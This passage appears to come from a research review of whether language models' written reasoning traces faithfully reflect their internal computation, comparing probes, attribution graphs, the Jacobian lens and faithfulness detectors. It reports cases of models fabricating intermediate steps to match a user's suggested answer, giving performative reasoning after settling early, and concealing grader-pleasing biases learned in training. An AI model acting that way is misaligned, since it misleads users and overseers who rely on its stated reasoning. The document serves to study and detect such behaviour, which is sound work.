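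METR suggests making misconduct hard enough that a model has to reason in writing to carry it out. For example, an investigator could question two copies of a model separately, so that they would have to coordinate on a lie. This would not help much with a bias that requires almost no reasoning. METR gives the example of a model that takes a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a résumé, and expects that the trace may contain no sign of it. An employer could better detect that bias by changing the name on the résumé and comparing the decisions.

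## Checking the text against readings from inside the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They compared this explanation with what they could trace of the model's computation.

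The model had followed two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

The explanation is partly right, because the model did use the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. But the researchers found no carried 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do sums by a separate process, so its explanation doesn't have to match its method.

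This explanation came after the answer, whereas a trace comes before the answer and can help produce it. The case is good evidence that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but weak evidence about whether traces are faithful.

### Probes, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens

An internal reading uses a model's activations to estimate what the model is representing or computing. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier like the one Jeong and colleagues trained to recover labels from activations. A successful probe meets Harding's criterion of information but not, by itself, her criterion of use.

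An attribution graph is more ambitious, because it also estimates what affects what. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method, which Lindsey and colleagues applied to the sum as follows:

1. Train a replacement for part of the model, built from features, such as one for numbers that end in 9. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the replacement on one prompt, keep the original model's attention pattern, and add a correction wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's.
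3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the features and outputs it contributes to, and delete the weak ones.
4. Group similar features by hand, then suppress or swap them in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that was not about arithmetic. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volume number is the year minus 1959. It predicted 1995, but when the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, it predicted 1998.

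Lindsey and colleagues also examined the working that the model wrote before its final answer. In one problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user had suggested the answer was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that this number came from 4 ÷ 5, so the model had worked backwards from the suggestion. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model actually calculating the root, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

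These comparisons are directly relevant to traces, but there are only a few, and the researchers had a clear guess beforehand about what they would find. They say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't explain why the model paid attention to the user's suggestion.

The Jacobian lens describes activations by the words they make a model more inclined to write, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, begin by measuring how a small change in one layer's activations at one token would change the last layer's activations, at that token and at later ones. The average of these effects over 1,000 prompts is a table of numbers, J, for that layer. For activations h, the reading is then

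lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

J converts the activations into their average effect on the last layer, and norm rescales the result. W and softmax, the model's usual last steps, then give every token a probability. The most probable tokens are the reading. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out what an activation disposes the model to say, whatever the text.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

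The lens can identify only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In one set of experiments, swaps worked badly for number words, which suggests either that the model handles small numbers in some other way or that the lens reads from the wrong place. Either would be a problem for anyone using the lens to check arithmetic.

A correct reading can also be irrelevant to what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings for both tasks, but only naming the author depended on it.

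### Settling on an answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared when a model settles on an answer with when its text reaches one. They gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and examined the traces at many points in three ways. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far. They also cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the text had reached. Ordinary probes that used a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used probes that learn which tokens to weigh most.

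On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. For R1, the probe's rate of improvement differed from the monitor's by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

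One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began, and that confidence didn't change. R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. The forced answers are good evidence that the model didn't need the rest of its trace. They are better evidence than the reruns by Du and colleagues, which let the model continue reasoning. But the monitor can't identify an answer until the text points to one, so there will be a gap on any easy question unless the trace opens with its answer. When the trace goes through the options, it may accurately record a check that didn't change the answer. The claim that R1 needed to recall the term is harder to defend.

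The researchers also counted how often R1's text changed course, for example by backtracking. In the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, this happened 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The researchers write in their abstract that such changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's reading shifts a lot. That seems too strong, because if the two groups of traces were equally long, about a quarter of the changes would be in the confident ones.

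On MMLU-Redux, R1's written reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading, while gpt-oss-120b's tended to come before one. This pattern depended on how the researchers defined a shift. A reader who sees "wait" in a trace therefore can't assume that the model changed course at that moment.

Even on hard questions, some of the text may come after the answer is settled. Stopping R1 on GPQA-Diamond once the probe's confidence reached 80% halved the number of tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

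### A detector for unfaithful traces

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to detect unfaithful reasoning. They took pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and ran both through a model. At each layer, and for each fifth of the trace, they calculated the average difference in activations between the faithful and unfaithful traces. They then used the Jacobian lens to translate these differences into words, such as "assess" and "provided". For a new trace, the detector measures how strongly the activations match these words, where they match, and how the match changes through the layers and the text. A simple classifier uses these measurements to judge whether the trace is faithful.

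The table gives average balanced accuracy over five sets of traces. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' detector | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Best other method | 0.655 | 0.644 |
| Language model judging the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |

The comparison with the judges is weak evidence of how much a good reader could learn from the text, because the judges were small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and the researchers turned off their reasoning. On one of the five sets, a judge only had to say whether the trace disclosed that a hint had influenced the answer, and the Llama judge did worse than guessing, with a score of 0.425.

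A more serious difficulty is that other models wrote most of the traces, and the researchers replayed the text through Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. When Qwen3-4B processes a trace by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its activations played no part in producing Gemini's answer and can reflect only what Qwen3-4B picks up from the text. The detector therefore mainly assesses the text more accurately than the judges do, rather than comparing a trace with the computation that produced it. Still, a small model's activations seem to contain signs of unfaithfulness that small models miss when asked to judge.

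The detector also loses accuracy on subjects it wasn't trained on. When it was trained on one of four subject areas and tested on another, it kept 88 to 90% of its balanced accuracy. Guessing scores 0.5, so a fall from about 0.72 to 0.64 removes roughly a third of the detector's advantage over chance.

### Where the labels come from

Four of the five sets come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has over 1,000 traces by four models on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Shen, Wang and colleagues say there is no direct ground truth because nobody can observe the internal reasoning. Instead, two experts labelled each trace from its text. They looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, which were the most common, and explanations that seemed to justify an answer already chosen.

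The experts discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was between 0.81 and 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they could all have made the same errors. They would probably accept a smooth trace from a model that had recalled its answer, and they might reject a faithful trace that skipped a step. They labelled 52% of traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of traces with correct answers. Perhaps unfaithful reasoning goes wrong more often, or visible mistakes made the experts suspicious. These labels measure plausibility to careful readers, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against treating as faithfulness.

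The fifth set is from BonaFide, published by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues in 2026. Wang and colleagues describe the part they used as a hint test with misleading hints, in which a trace that credits an invented source also counts as unfaithful. Except when the answer occasionally matches the hint by coincidence, the experimenters know one cause of the answer because they planted it. They don't know the rest of the process, so a trace could credit the hint and still include steps that the model never took.

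Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to set a model's reason for an answer in advance. Suppose one copy of a model has been led to believe that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy but not for the second. A good measure of faithfulness should score the faithful explanation higher, and one that scored at random would do so half the time.

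The seven measures tested included four from Lanham and colleagues: cutting the trace short, inserting mistakes, rewording it and replacing it with dots. None beat guessing on every task with both models. On questions like the Rihanna one, the dots test picked the right explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other. Rewording did best, but was significantly better than guessing in only five of eight comparisons.

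Some of the lowest scores are misleading. A yes-or-no measure gets no credit when it rates both explanations the same, so it can score close to 0 without ever rating the wrong one higher. This is probably why two of the measures never scored above 0.08.

The true reason is also less certain than the design suggests. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava gave the model its new belief in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. To check whether the model had adopted the belief, they tested whether it predicted the matching explanation better than the other. It nearly always did on the Rihanna questions, but it did less than half the time on a task about capital cities, so the labels for that task may often be wrong.

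### Checking the readings

When a trace and an internal reading disagree, either may be wrong. A probe depends on the labels someone chose for it, an attribution graph describes a replacement model, and the Jacobian lens relies on an average over other texts. Each is a representation of the computation, so anyone who doubts the trace can doubt the reading for the same reason, and then doubt whatever supports the reading.

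Checking the text against a probe is sometimes circular, because the probe's training labels came from reading the text. Jeong and colleagues trained their probes on GPT-5's judgments of the text, which matched the majority human judgment on 76% of a sample. Most of Wang and colleagues' labels also came from readers. If those readers mistook plausible traces for faithful ones, a detector that reproduced their labels perfectly would repeat the mistake. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* avoids this problem because its label is the model's final answer, which anyone can look up.

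Interventions can stop the regress because their results are visible in the output. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. We can see that the prediction was right without interpreting more activations. For the same reason, the researchers gave more weight to effects on the output than to effects on other features, some of which their procedure guarantees.

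Gurnee and colleagues made similar swaps on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed as predicted 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap could fail because the reading was wrong, the swap was too weak, or the model reached the answer another way. It could also succeed by accident, like the false carry that Sutter and colleagues found. For example, the direction for "spider" might contain some "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it worked out "8".

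Such interventions have mostly covered one or two hidden steps in a short prompt. The cosine problem comes closest to testing a written step. None of these studies uses interventions to check every step of a long trace.

Another way to stop the regress is to take readings from a model whose computation is already known. Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network is an example, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the idea to attribution graphs. But known mechanisms tend to be simple, so a method that works on them may fail on a large model.

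Researchers can give a large model a known goal more easily than a known computation. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that others had trained to satisfy its automatic graders' supposed biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal those biases. They found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 conversations they tested, but in only one of the same texts when the conversation format was removed. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add a rhyme about a poem it had just written, another behavior meant to please the graders, from about 48% to 12%.

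When the model recommended chocolate for soup, the features for the graders' biases contributed to the answer, and suppressing them changed it to vegetables. But cooking features unrelated to the graders had a stronger influence, so an explanation based only on the model's training would have been incomplete.

Agreement among methods also helps if their errors differ. Attribution graphs showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it began the second line of a couplet. The Jacobian lens later found the same kind of planning in another couplet, with "fight" as the planned rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the plan changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan had also affected the word before the rhyme. Attribution graphs use features learned from data, while the Jacobian lens calculates the effects of small changes,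 so the two methods are unlikely to share every error. But both assume that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, which may not always be true.

In *Reasoning Theater*, both the probe and the forced answer indicated that large models settle on an answer early when questions are easy. Their results differed more for smaller models, where the probe became more accurate as the trace went on but the forced answer hardly improved. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the interruption may disrupt a model because it isn't text the model would have written. If so, the forced answer can underestimate how early a small model settles.

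None of these studies makes the full comparison that Campbell and Fiske proposed, so two methods that seem to agree about faithfulness may both be measuring something simpler, such as how easy the question is.
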